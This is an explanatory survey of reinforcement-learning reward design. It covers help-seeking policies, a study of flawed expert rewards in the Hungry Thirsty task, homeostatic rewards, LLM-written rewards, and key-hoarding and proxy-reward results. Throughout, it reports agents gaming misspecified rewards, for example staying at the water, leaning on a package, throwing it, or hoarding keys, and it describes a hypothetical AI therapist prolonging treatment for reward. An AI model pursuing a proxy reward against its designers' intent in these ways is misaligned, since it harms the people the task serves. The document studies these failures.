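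After training, changing this input alone changed how often the gate called the expert. The success rate rose by 16 percentage points when the expert took 4% of the steps, and passed 92% when the expert took 17%. An agent that called the expert at random needed it for 41% of the steps to pass 90%. In 131 episodes, the agent succeeded 82% of the time with human helpers, 88% with the route planner that had served as the expert in training, and 56% with no help.

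Other researchers have worked out a separate policy for each price. Min, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Regulation and Requesting Interventions*, studied simulated household tasks in which an agent could pay a price r to have a better model choose its next action. Their rule is to ask when

extra chance of success > r × extra requests,

where the extra requests include any that follow later in the task. Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Your Advisor*, trained a gate to decide when a cheaper language model should consult a stronger one while fixing software problems.

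| | Household tasks: requests | Household tasks: success | Software tasks: consultations | Software tasks: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 0 | 30.0% | 0 | 18.0% |
| High price | 0.4 | 47.5% | 1.55 | 29.3% |
| Middle price | 1.0 | 62.5% | 2.03 | 34.0% |
| Low price | 2.2 | 60.0% | 2.78 | 48.0% |
| Better model throughout | 7.8 | 67.5% | – | 62.0% |

In both studies, a higher price led to fewer requests and usually less success. The household agent did slightly better at the middle price than at the low one, but the difference was only one task out of 40 test tasks.

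The timing of requests mattered as well as their number. Household agents that made requests at random succeeded 47.5% of the time with 1.1 requests per task, compared with 62.5% and 1.0 requests for the middle-price policy. On the software tasks, random consultation gave 28% success with 2.53 consultations. Even when consultations were well timed, the cheaper model sometimes did not follow the stronger model's advice, and this was the main problem in 58% of the gate's remaining failures on those tasks.

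Min and colleagues also tried asking for help whenever the task looked difficult, but this did worse than asking at random. After one helpful action the task looked easier, so the weaker model took over, soon got into difficulty and needed help again. Help at a given moment may not change the outcome, even when the chance of failure is high.

Designers can also reward good questions directly. Ramrakhya, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help*, trained a simulated robot to ask questions such as whether its user wanted the red cup. When rewarded only for completing parts of the task, the robot performed little better than chance. It learned when the reward was based on a language model's judgement of its questions and actions. Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, used records of how helpful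 past interventions had been. Their robot sent fewer unnecessary alerts and gave novice supervisors more support without making experts perform worse.

### Giving the policy the price

The gate in *Ask4Help* chose among a fixed set of preferences. Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, instead gave a language model the price as a number in its instructions. The model received questions that were often ambiguous. It could guess what the user meant, answer several versions of the question, or first ask which one the user meant. Its reward was

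accuracy − α × clarifying questions − β × words in the answer,

with accuracy on a scale from 0 to 100. If asking is expected to raise accuracy by 10 points, the model should ask when α is 2 but not when it is 20.

The researchers varied both penalties between conversations during training. The trained model asked a clarifying question in 54.8% of conversations when α was 0, 42.7% when it was 2, and 18.3% when it was 20. It also responded sensibly to penalties it had not seen in training, so one policy can work across a continuous range of them.

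Telling a model the penalty for asking questions without training it to use that information was less reliable. As α rose from 0 to 20, the share of conversations in which Gemini 2.5 Flash asked questions rose from 24% to 50%, while the share for the newer Gemini 3 Flash fell from 34% to 22%.

Even the trained model was better at adjusting how often it asked overall than at choosing which questions to drop. Berant and colleagues looked at cases where the same rise in price should have changed the model's decision to ask. The model made the right change in 45% of these cases on one set of questions and 62% on another.

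### Confidently wrong

An agent that is confidently wrong has no incentive to measure or ask. Suppose the real probability of fire is 30%, but the warehouse robot estimates it at 0.1%. It values a picture at 9 × 0.001 = 0.009 and doesn't take one, because taking it would reduce the reward by 0.5. The picture would actually be worth 9 × 0.3 = 2.7. This is the non-use trap with information as the resource, because without pictures the robot can't correct its estimate unless it learns of the fires some other way.

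*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) found this problem in CoinRun, a game in which the agent has to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the far right, so the agent learned to run right. The researchers then moved the coin and let the agent ask an expert for help when it was unsure which action to take. The agent rarely asked when it came across the coin in the middle of a level, and asked mostly at the far wall, after it had passed the coin.

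Asking at random times worked better than asking based on any of the five measures of the agent's uncertainty about its actions, apparently because the agent's network did not represent the coin at all. To investigate, the researchers trained two helpers on the new levels to decide when to ask. The helper that received the game's images asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was visible and never when it was not. The helper that received only the agent's internal representation asked 6.1% of the time when the coin was visible and 13.4% when it was not.

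Language models have a similar weakness. When Sowietzki and colleagues let the system's own language model decide when to request advice, it did so only 0.41 times per software task, and 77% of those requests came in the last third of the work. Their learned gate uses the stage of the work, whether an error message has appeared, and whether the model has already received advice, but not the model's stated confidence. However, a mistaken approach can run without producing an error message, and they trained the gate only on tasks similar to those in the test.

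Occasional checks at random times don't depend on the agent's confidence. If the overconfident warehouse robot bought a picture on one step in 20, it would pay an average of 0.025 a step. About three in ten pictures would show a fire, instead of the one in a thousand it expected, so it would soon have evidence that its estimate was wrong.

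## Eating and drinking only when it helps

Designers can be confident in a reward that favours a policy nobody wanted. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) watched 30 reinforcement-learning experts write a reward for a simple task about eating and drinking. More than half of the rewards failed to express the task.

The task, Hungry Thirsty, comes from a 2009 paper by Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto. An agent moves around a small grid with food in one corner, water in another and a few walls. On each step it can move one cell, eat or drink. Eating works only at the food and only when the agent is not thirsty, and it prevents hunger for one step. Drinking at the water ends thirst, which returns with a probability of 10% on each later step. An episode lasts 200 steps, and the designer wants the agent to be hungry for as few of them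 as possible.

Water is useful here only because it lets the agent eat. The agent should drink when it is thirsty, then return to the food. It observes its location and whether it is hungry or thirsty, which is nearly all the information it needs.

### What the experts wrote

The participants were 17 PhD students, seven advanced undergraduates, five master's students and a postdoctoral researcher. They had an hour to choose a reward, a learning algorithm and its settings, and the designers of the ten best agents received a bonus. Each reward consisted of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst.

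A simple, correct reward function would give 1 point for each step without hunger and 0 otherwise, and every available algorithm could learn from it. But 97% of the participants added rewards or penalties to guide the agent, and they tried about four different reward functions each.

Booth and colleagues calculated the best policy under each final reward and checked whether that policy ate as often as the best policy under the simple reward. Of the 30 rewards, 25 passed when the food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 14 passed when they were in opposite corners.

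One participant submitted this reward, in points per step:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −1 | 0.3 |
| Not hungry | −0.35 | 1 |

The best policy under this reward is to stay at the water and drink forever, even though the participant's ranking of the four conditions from worst to best looks reasonable.

By a rough estimate, an agent can earn more by drinking repeatedly than by making a long trip to eat. Suppose the food is nine steps from the water, the longest distance on the smaller of the study's two grids. The agent walks to the food, eats ten times, which is about the average before thirst returns, and walks back. It earns 9 × 0.3 = 2.7 points on the way there, 10 for the meals and −9 on the way back, for a total of 3.7 points over 28 steps, or about 0.13 a step. An agent that keeps drinking and never eats earns about 0.3 a step. Even 0.13 is an overestimate, because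 61% of the time the agent will become thirsty before it reaches the food.

A reward can work when the food is close and fail when it is far away. Another participant gave 0.5 points for being only hungry, 0.5 for being only thirsty, 1 for being neither and −0.05 for being both. With the food three steps away, the same kind of trip earns 0.71 a step, more than the 0.5 for staying at the water. With the food nine steps away, the trip earns only 0.50 a step even if the agent happens to arrive without getting thirsty, so on average the agent does better by staying at the water. A designer who saw only the layout with the closer food would miss this problem.

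This second participant had explained aloud that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would keep the agent at the water. Only 30% of participants commented like this on how rewards add up over time. Most participants (83%) talked about how good each condition was in itself, which Booth and colleagues consider the main cause of the invalid rewards.

Computing the returns of a few known behaviours would have caught the error. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues turned this check into a score in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025). A person ranks several behaviours, and a program ranks them by their returns. If there are no ties, the score is the fraction of pairs of behaviours on which the two rankings agree, minus the fraction on which they disagree.

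Suppose a designer ranks trips to the food first, staying at the water second and wandering about hungry and thirsty last. The reward in the table puts staying at the water first, so the two rankings differ on one pair out of three and the score is (2 − 1)/3 = 0.33. If the designer had forgotten to include staying at the water, the reward would get a perfect score of 1, so the check depends on someone thinking to include the behavior that the reward wrongly favors.

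Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 practitioners to choose between rewards for Hungry Thirsty. Participants picked rewards that trained good agents 41% more often when they could see the score. They were choosing among existing rewards, which is easier than writing one.

### Rewards that suit one algorithm

A reward can express the task correctly and still work much better with one algorithm than with another. Booth and colleagues collected 107 rewards that participants had tried and that were valid in the easier layouts, then trained agents on each with four algorithms.

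One of these rewards gave −0.1 for being both hungry and thirsty, 0.2 for being only hungry, 0.5 for being only thirsty and 1 for being neither. Agents trained with DDQN, which learns action values with a neural network, avoided hunger on an average of 232,055 of their million training steps. Agents trained with A2C, which learns a policy alongside its value estimates, averaged 107 steps. In 30 further runs, the averages were about 139,000 for DDQN and 15,000 for A2C, so the original gap was partly luck, but a large difference remained.

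The discount factor, γ, also affected how often agents avoided hunger. In another experiment, agents earned 0.1 points on each step when they were neither hungry nor thirsty and lost 1 point on every other step. They avoided hunger on about 24% of training steps when γ was 0.8 and on about 3% when it was 0.99.

A reward's rank with one algorithm was a poor predictor of its rank with another. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship, PPO and A2C scored 0.25, and the other pairs of algorithms scored between −0.08 and 0.13. Noise probably explains some of the difference, since the researchers trained only ten agents for each combination. The simple reward of 1 point for each step without hunger ranked first with both PPO and A2C.

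The participants often abandoned rewards that would have worked better with other algorithms. One participant tried a reward with which DDQN agents avoided hunger on 138,092 training steps, then submitted one with which they avoided it on only 1,031. By the researchers' main measure, 15 of 22 participants had discarded a reward that did clearly better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. This criterion is generous, because trying several rewards gave a participant several chances to meet it by luck. When the researchers averaged over the three algorithms instead, the count was 11 of 24.

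Booth and colleagues, like Knox, would keep the reward that defines the task separate from the one that helps an algorithm learn it. Researchers can then use the task reward to compare algorithms fairly, even if they trained them with different rewards.

### Rewarding the change in a need

The agent stayed at the water because it earned points for every step without thirst. A designer can instead reward changes in thirst. If the agent earns 0.3 when its thirst ends and loses 0.3 when thirst returns, it gains nothing overall by staying at the water.

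Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, built a model of animal behaviour on this principle. Homeostasis is the process by which a body keeps quantities such as temperature and blood sugar near a target. Keramati and Gutkin call the distance from the target the drive, D, and define the reward as the amount by which an outcome reduces it:

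r = D(before) − D(after).

Suppose the target is 10 and a meal adds 3.

| Level before the meal | Level after | Distance before | Distance after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7 | 6 | 3 | +3 |
| 8 | 11 | 2 | 1 | +1 |
| 11 | 14 | 1 | 4 | −3 |

An agent at level 8 gains 1 point from its first meal and loses 3 from its second, so it should eat once and stop. A meal of this size brings the agent closer to the target whenever its level is below 8.5. A fixed reward of 1 per meal would keep it eating indefinitely.

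With plain distance, a meal is worth 3 points at level 4 and also at level 1, although the second agent is much hungrier. If the drive is the square of the distance, the meal is worth 36 − 9 = 27 at level 4 and 81 − 36 = 45 at level 1. Keramati and Gutkin use a more general formula for several needs,

D = (Σ |target − level|ⁿ)^(1/m),

where the sum runs over all the needs. They choose n > m > 1 so that food is worth more to a hungrier animal, as experiments on animals suggest.

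This reward is closely related to potential-based shaping. If the potential is −D and there is no discounting, the two formulas are identical, and the rewards along any path add up to D(start) − D(end). This is harmless when the rewards are added to another reward. But if they are the agent's only reward, the agent can starve for most of an episode without reducing its total reward, as long as it ends at the right level.

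Keramati and Gutkin proved that discounting solves this problem. For an agent that acts in separate steps, a little algebra shows how:

D_t − D_{t+1} = (D_t − γD_{t+1}) − (1 − γ)D_{t+1}.

The part in brackets is potential-based shaping, which does not affect the ranking of policies in a task that continues indefinitely. The rest is a penalty on each step, equal to 1 − γ times the distance from the target. With γ = 0.99, the penalty is in effect 1% of the distance on each step, so the agent does best by reaching the target quickly and staying close to it.

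An agent that learns from this reward can also act before a need arises. Rats that repeatedly receive alcohol after a signal learn to raise their body temperature at the signal, which offsets the cooling that the alcohol causes. Keramati and Gutkin reproduced this in a simulation where the agent could respond to the signal or do nothing. The agent learned to respond more often because responding led to smaller temperature deviations later, whereas a simple thermostat would have waited until the temperature had dropped.

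The model also uses taste as a proxy for a meal's effect. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that the brain relies on this estimate because the body takes time to absorb food. If taste leads the brain to overestimate how much the meal will reduce the drive, the animal may overeat.

### Letting the agent see its own level

Under this reward, the same meal earns 1 point at one moment and loses 3 the next, so the reward seems to change as the agent eats. Standard reinforcement learning assumes a fixed reward, but the designer can make this one fixed by adding the agent's internal level to the state. The reward r(x), where x is the situation outside the agent, becomes r(x, u), where u is the level inside. A meal that raises the level from 8 to 11 then always earns 1 point, and one that raises it from 11 to 14 always loses 3.

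The repair is therefore a form of context encoding, and it works only if the agent can also observe u. The survey *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots* (2017) notes that the state must include internal variables. In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025), agents observe their surroundings and their own internal condition. In one version of the experiment, they also observe their partner's internal condition.

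An agent that cannot see its level has the same problem as the warehouse robot without a camera. In principle, it could work out its level from everything it has eaten so far, but a single number that summarizes this history is much easier to learn from.

### Agents that never learned to stop

*From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing* (Pihlakas, 2025) tests whether standard algorithms can learn to keep a need near its target. Its benchmark consists of nine tasks in a walled 5-by-5 grid. In the simplest, the agent earns points for eating, and more is always better. Others add dangerous tiles, wandering predators, food that regrows, or a second agent that needs the same food. In the homeostatic tasks, agents can observe their food or drink level and lose points when it is too low or too high. Two of these tasks also contain gold or silver, which agents can collect without limit.

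Pihlakas trained agents with DQN (an earlier form of DDQN), PPO and A2C, using three network designs for each, and repeated the training from scratch 100 times per combination, for about a million steps each time. For comparison, one agent acted at random and another followed hand-written rules. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, played one practice episode and one test episode of each task, with access to a text record of what had happened.

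The table shows average scores in layouts that differed between training and testing, with the best of the three network designs for each algorithm.

| Task | Random | DQN | PPO | A2C | GPT-4o-mini | Hand-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eat as much as possible | 0.85 | 19.88 | 9.46 | 0.62 | 19.95 | 19.90 |
| Eat food that regrows | 9.04 | 1.91 | 4.67 | 1.66 | 1.05 | 0.64 |
| Keep food near a target | −90.75 | −90.68 | −92.28 | −92.29 | −92.75 | 8.20 |
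| Keep food and drink near targets | −181.76 | −182.10 | −184.48 | −184.54 | −185.50 | 16.12 |
| Share one source of food | −87.45 | −81.79 | −88.87 | −88.99 | 11.35 | 41.50 |

DQN and GPT-4o-mini were nearly perfect when more food was always better, but they did about as badly as the random agent when they had to keep food near a target level. The results for PPO and A2C are less informative because these algorithms struggled even with the simplest task.

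The hand-written rules scored 8.20 with one need and 16.12 with two, so the targets were achievable and the scoring rewarded the intended behaviour. The agents could also see their levels. This suggests that the agents failed to learn, rather than that the reward was faulty, by the same test used for the warehouse robot. Training and testing in the same layout helped only a little, raising DQN's best score with one need to −72.91.

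The published scores combine the penalties for consuming too little and too much, so they don't show that the agents ate too much. Some scores suggest that agents consumed too little. GPT-4o-mini scored exactly −92.75 with one need and exactly twice that with two. In the fixed layouts, two of the three A2C designs got exactly the same pair of scores. An agent that overate would probably score differently depending on how quickly it found the food, so the most likely explanation is that these agents never ate or drank.

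Overuse is easier to see in the task with regrowing food. Food grows back more slowly when little is left, and not at all once it is gone. The random agent scored highest because it took a while to find the food, which gave the food time to spread across the map. Even the agent that followed hand-written rules ate too fast.

### Language models that went past the target

A text version of the benchmark provides clearer evidence of overeating. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) removed the map, so a language model only had to state how much to consume at each of 100 steps. After each step, the model received its new levels, which also drifted up or down at random. The paper tested GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, two small models from 2024.

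Both models mostly stayed near the target when they had one need to meet, but with two they sometimes began well and then consumed far too much for one of them. In one trial, GPT-4o-mini kept both levels near their target of 100 for about 40 steps, then kept consuming for the second need even though its level was already too high. That level ended 227 units above the target.

In another trial, the model raised its consumption by about 5 units at a time until it took 325 units in a single step. It ended 10,978 units above the target. In the published steps, the other level stayed within about 10 units of its target, so the model had not simply lost track of the task.

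The models also had trouble managing a resource that regrows. Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to take too much, which slowed regrowth. In one trial, GPT-4o-mini cycled between taking 2, 3 and 4 units for no apparent reason, even when the stock was full.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose compare these failures to runaway optimization, but they also offer a simpler explanation. The models could see their earlier answers and may have continued the pattern instead of responding to the current levels. If so, hiding the earlier answers might help, since the task did not require them. The researchers selected trials to illustrate the failures and gave no overall rates, so it is unclear how common they were. Newer models may also behave differently.

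### Bounded needs as a safety measure

Pihlakas sees bounded needs as a way to make AI systems safer. An agent that earns a point for every paperclip always gains by making more, whatever the side effects, while an agent with a target of 100 has no reason to make the 101st. If the agent also has other needs, extra paperclips cannot make up for a shortfall in those, so it has less to gain from extreme actions.

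Capping the agent's reward at a target may not limit how hard it tries to reach that target. Suppose an agent loses 1 point unless there are exactly 100 paperclips in a box, and it is 99% sure that there are. Guarding the box until it is 99.9% sure raises its expected score by 0.009 points. If there is no penalty for effort, the agent should do this and then aim for 99.99%.

An action cost of 0.01 would make the extra guarding not worthwhile. Critics object that a capable agent could avoid this cost by building a second agent without it to do the guarding. Supporters reply that the first agent should have many needs, and that its reward should count any harm the second agent does to those needs. This answer seems right, but it only works if the reward can detect what the second agent is doing. Supporters also regard bounded needs as only one of several properties a safe agent must have.

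The designer still has to choose the right targets, because an agent with a target of 1,000 will overuse a resource when 100 would be enough. If the penalty is the squared distance from the target, moving one unit closer earns the agent 19 points when it is 10 units away, but only 1 point when it is one unit away. This helps the agent attend to its most urgent need, but someone who pushes one need far from its target can make the agent neglect almost everything else.

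### Rewards written by language models

Language models can now write rewards. Eureka (2023) uses a model to write several reward programs, trains an agent on each, and gives the model statistics about the results to help it improve the best one. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) adds a step in which the model is also given videos of the trained agents. Its system, RDA, uses GPT-5 to split an instruction into smaller steps, judge from the videos how well the agent completed each one, and revise the reward. It repeats this five times.

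The researchers tested RDA on simulated robots. They measured whether the robot achieved the goal and how closely it followed the instructions, which another language model rated from 0 to 1. On 12 tabletop tasks, robots trained with RDA succeeded 90% of the time, compared with 87% for Eureka, 74% for detailed rewards written by people, and 17% for a reward for success alone. Rewarding only success, which would have worked well for Booth's participants, is therefore not enough for harder tasks.

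On four tasks with a humanoid robot, RDA's rewards led to 42% success, slightly less than Eureka's, but the robot followed the instructions much better (a rating of 0.70 against 0.47). Rewards written by people led to 8% success and a rating of 0.25 for following instructions. When the instruction was to push a package gently to a target, the robot trained with Eureka's rewards threw it.

RDA's first reward had a similar flaw. The robot moved the package by leaning on it with its torso, which counted as success but was rated only 0.30. After being given the video, the model rewrote the reward to give points for pushing only while both hands touched the package. The rating eventually rose to 0.68.

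Watching the agent should also expose an error like the one in Hungry Thirsty, since a video would show the agent drinking but never eating. But Lee and colleagues did not test RDA on that task or on one with a costly resource. RDA is still trial and error, though faster, and it works better with more trials. On two tasks, using eight rewards per round instead of one increased success from 20% to 100%, and each reward required a full training run.

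RDA may also tune its rewards to one algorithm, as the experts did. The researchers trained every robot with SAC and did not check whether the finished rewards worked with other algorithms. Because language models both guided the revisions and rated the results, the ratings may be biased towards behaviour that looks right to a language model.

The system also repeated the experts' most common mistake in at least one task. A humanoid robot was supposed to catch a basketball and throw it into a hoop. The rewards for catching the ball discouraged the robot from trying to throw it, much as the reward for not being thirsty kept the other agent at the water. Lee and colleagues suggest telling the robot which step of the task it is on, which would be another use of context encoding.

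## Collecting a resource instead of using it

A reward for having a resource can discourage an agent from using it. An agent rewarded only for using the resource can still hoard it if collecting more was always worthwhile during training.

### When holding earns more than using

Suppose an agent earns 0.1 points for each step it holds an item and a one-time reward of 5 points for using it. Over 100 steps, holding the item earns 10 points, twice as much as using it immediately. An agent that knows when the episode will end can earn 14.9 points by holding the item for 99 steps and using it on the last.

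If the task has no fixed end, the agent never uses the item. With γ = 0.99, holding it forever is worth 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10 points. Using it after t steps is worth 10 − 5 × 0.99^t, which increases with t, so waiting is always better.

This agent would use the item only if holding it earned less than 0.05 a step. With γ = 0.999, the limit falls to 0.005. The more weight an agent gives to later rewards, the smaller the holding reward needed to make it keep the item unused.

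### A small reward for the means

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes a three-state example in which a slight error in the reward leads to the worst possible policy. The states could represent searching for a key, holding a key and opening a chest.

| State | True reward | "Move" leads to | "Stay" leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching | 0 | Holding a key, with probability ε; otherwise searching | Searching |
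| Holding a key | −1 | Opening a chest | Holding a key |
| Opening a chest | M | Searching | Searching |

The designer wants the highest average reward per step. Let M be 100 and ε be 0.01. An agent that always moves spends an average of 100 steps searching, one step holding a key and one step opening a chest. It earns 99 points every 102 steps, or about 0.97 per step. An agent that finds a key and keeps it averages −1 per step in the long run, the lowest average any policy can have.

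Now suppose the designer replaces the −1 for holding a key with a small positive reward.

| Policy | True reward per step | With 0.5 for holding a key | With 5 for holding a key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always move | 0.97 | 0.99 | 1.03 |
| Find a key and keep it | −1 | 0.5 | 5 |

A reward of 0.5 for holding the key leaves the best policy unchanged, but a reward of 5 makes keeping the key far better than opening chests. If searching earns nothing, the agent should keep the key whenever this reward exceeds εM/(1 + ε), which is 0.99 here, or less than 1% of the reward for opening a chest.

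Marklund and colleagues identify two properties that make an environment this sensitive. The agent can't often return to high-reward states, and it can stay indefinitely in states that lead to high reward but give well below average reward themselves. If the agent found a key on every search step, the reward for holding one would have to exceed 50 before hoarding became worthwhile.

They also consider a proxy reward that mixes the true reward of each state with its value, meaning the future reward the agent can expect from there:

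(1 − β) × reward + β × value.

Holding a key has almost as high a value as opening a chest, because the chest is only one step away. With the numbers above, a β of just over 2% is enough to make the agent keep its key. Marklund and colleagues proved that, for any β above zero, the proxy's best policy earns −1 per step once M is large enough and ε is small enough. The proof covers only this example, and they leave a more general theorem to future work.

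### Learning the wrong reward from people's choices

Designers can introduce this error by learning a reward from human judgments. In a common method, people choose between two short clips of behaviour, and an algorithm fits a reward function to their choices. The algorithm assumes that people tend to choose the clip with more reward, but people also think about what will happen after the clip ends.

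Suppose a person compares two clips, one ending with the agent holding a key and the other with it still searching. Neither shows the agent opening a chest. The person chooses the first clip because the agent is now close to opening a chest, but the algorithm learns to assign reward to holding a key in itself.

Marklund and colleagues proved that this method can learn each state's value instead of its reward (β = 1). Their proof assumes that people judge future reward correctly, that each comparison shows two single steps from the same state, and that the comparisons link all the states. It also assumes unlimited data, so collecting more choices would not correct the mistake. With longer clips, the method learns a mixture of reward and value, which can still cause hoarding.

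Some evidence of this comes from video games. In 2018, Borja Ibarz and co-workers trained agents on Atari games using learned rewards. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent had to climb a ladder to reach a key, but it stayed on the top rung. The learned reward was high there, and completing the level would have ended the game and any further reward.

Marklund and colleagues describe a hypothetical AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder that could have a similar problem. Asking a patient to resist a compulsion for a minute is a step towards a cure. If the learned reward assigns value to that step for its own sake, the system could get more reward by repeating the exercise than by curing the patient, because a cured patient would leave.

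An alternative is to treat people's choices as evidence of an action's advantage, which measures how much worse the action is than the best one available. In the three-state example, keeping a key has an advantage of −1.97 and moving on has 0, so an agent rewarded with these numbers would open the chest. Knox et al. (2024) found that exact advantages preserve the best policy, but agents did poorly when the learned advantages were only approximate.

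### Keys and chests

Agents can also hoard when the reward is correct. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021; conference version 2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues used PPO to train an agent to collect keys and open chests in a maze. The agent picked up any key it touched, and opening a chest used up one key. Only opening chests earned a reward.

The agent was trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys and tested in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. During testing, it made detours to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. Occasionally it tried to reach the keys shown in its own inventory in a corner of the screen, and spent the rest of the episode there with chests still unopened. Its return was much lower than in training, but the researchers did not report how often each behaviour occurred.

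The agent's detours delayed the chests and lowered its discounted return, so it was not exploiting a loophole. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent remains capable in a new situation but acts as if it had a different goal.

The training mazes were too similar to teach the agent whether its goal was to collect keys or to open chests. In a maze with three keys and ten chests, every key can open a chest, so the agent should eventually collect them all. In a maze with ten keys and three chests, a fourth key is worthless. The agent never encountered a worthless key during training, so although it could see every key and chest in a test maze, it had no experience of their numbers mattering. Langosco and colleagues suggest that collecting keys was also easier to learn because it happened more often than opening chests.

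A language model with no training on the task showed a weaker tendency to collect useless keys. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B navigate to a goal on a grid described in text. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key and reached the goal. When the researchers removed the door, it still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs but picked up the useless key in 17%. Of its moves that were not on a shortest route, 75% were towards the key.

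Another test used grids with two equally short routes, one of which contained a useless key. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs, whereas a model with no preference would presumably do so in about half. It reached the goal slightly less often than on the same grids without a key (71.4% compared with 75.5%). The model may associate keys with progress because keys usually open something in its training text.

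### Training with plentiful keys

More varied training can prevent these mistakes. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents on CoinRun, where agents learned to run right instead of finding the coin. Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents learned to find coins anywhere in a level after training with coins spread across only the last fifth.

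*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) rebuilt the keys-and-chests task with two kinds of maze, one with three keys and ten chests and the other with ten keys and three chests. With ordinary training, agents hoarded keys unless at least about 10% of the training mazes were the kind with ten keys. The paper also tracked how many keys the agents carried, since carrying more than three is pointless when there are only three chests. Agents that earned less in the test mazes generally carried more keys.

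If hoarding is harmful only in rare mazes, it barely affects the average return. Suppose the return in each maze lies between 0 and 1, and 1% of the mazes have plentiful keys. An agent that hoards in those mazes and plays perfectly in the others loses at most 0.01 on average. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible average return may therefore fail to remove the hoarding.

An agent that collects extra keys also loses little except time. With γ = 0.999, a detour of 20 steps lowers the discounted reward for the next chest by only 2%. In another maze task, an agent that went to the wrong object ended the episode without any reward. This larger loss may be why that task needed only about 1% of its levels to be varied.

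Abdel Sadek and colleagues then tried training on the mazes where the agent had the most to gain. They measured this as regret, the best possible return in a maze minus the agent's return. If an agent could open three chests but opens only one, its regret is about 2, so the method selects that maze more often. The researchers proved that a policy whose worst-case regret is close to the minimum performs nearly as well as possible on any mix of the available mazes.

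The method depends on knowing the best possible return. One version estimated it as the highest return the agent had ever achieved in each maze. With this estimate, the most flexible form of the method did worse than ordinary training on the task with keys and chests. If an agent hoards keys and has never opened all three chests, the estimate is too low and the agent's regret looks small.

The same method prevented hoarding when a program calculated the best return exactly, by comparing 21,600 possible orders for collecting keys and opening chests. This held at every nonzero share of plentiful-key mazes tested, down to one maze in 100,000. Few real tasks allow such a calculation, so better estimates of regret are still needed.

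### Rewards that leave something out

A reward for stock can also harm other tasks that use the same resources. Suppose the warehouse robot works ten hours a day, collecting extinguishers for x hours and patrolling for y hours. The benefit to the warehouse is ln x + ln y, so each extra hour on either task helps less than the one before. But the robot earns reward only for the extinguishers it collects.

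| Hours collecting | Hours patrolling | Benefit to the warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 2.20 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | −2.30 |

The reward looks good at first because moving hours from patrolling to collecting increases both the reward and the benefit until the two activities get equal hours. Moving more hours to collecting after that still increases the reward but reduces the benefit.

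Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) proved a general version of this result in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, people value several attributes of the world, and more of each is better. Limited resources force trade-offs among the attributes, and the proxy reward leaves out at least one of them. If the agent keeps increasing the proxy and the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, the agent could still take resources from it to increase a rewarded attribute.

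Reducing an attribute to its minimum isn't always bad. If an hour of collecting were always worth three hours of patrolling, the robot should never patrol. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore added conditions that guarantee harm: changing the world far enough in any direction must become impossible or undesirable, and an omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. The true benefit can then fall below any chosen level. If the robot had to patrol at least an hour a day, the damage would stop at the third row of the table.

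The theorem describes an agent that pursues its proxy to the limit. A trained agent may stop sooner, while pursuing the proxy still helps, but a designer cannot rely on this as agents become more capable.

One of the paper's repairs lets the reward refer to the full state and requires the agent to leave unmentioned attributes unchanged. Any increase in the proxy is then a real improvement. However, if the warehouse robot already collects for one hour and patrols for nine, it has no spare time and can't move towards the better split of five hours on each. Designers would also struggle to make an agent preserve a large and partly unknown set of attributes.

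The designer can also update the proxy as the world changes, for example by rewarding collecting until it takes five hours a day, then stopping the robot or changing the reward. In general, the designer rewards the attributes for which an extra unit of resources currently brings the most benefit. This guarantees improvement only if the robot doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly enough for the designer to react. If the robot can waste resources, it could destroy something valuable for a tiny gain in the proxy, and the only guaranteed way to avoid a loss is to switch it off immediately.

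### Choosing a repair

Rewarding only results removes the incentive to hold a resource for its own sake. This would solve the three-state example, but Langosco's agent hoarded keys even though it was rewarded only for opening chests. An agent may also learn slowly if it earns nothing until it has found a key and carried it to a chest. The designer still has to make the reward cover every result that matters.

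Shaping rewards with a potential based on how much of the resource the agent holds can help it learn without making hoarding worthwhile, because the added rewards cancel out. In the three-state example, with a potential of 5 for holding a key and no discounting, always moving still earns an average reward of 0.97 per step, and keeping the key still averages −1.

The potential could also count only useful keys, up to the number of chests left. With three chests left, a fourth key would add nothing to it. But this would not have helped agents trained only on mazes with three keys and ten chests. Every key was useful in those mazes, so the rewards would have been the same as with a potential that counted all keys.

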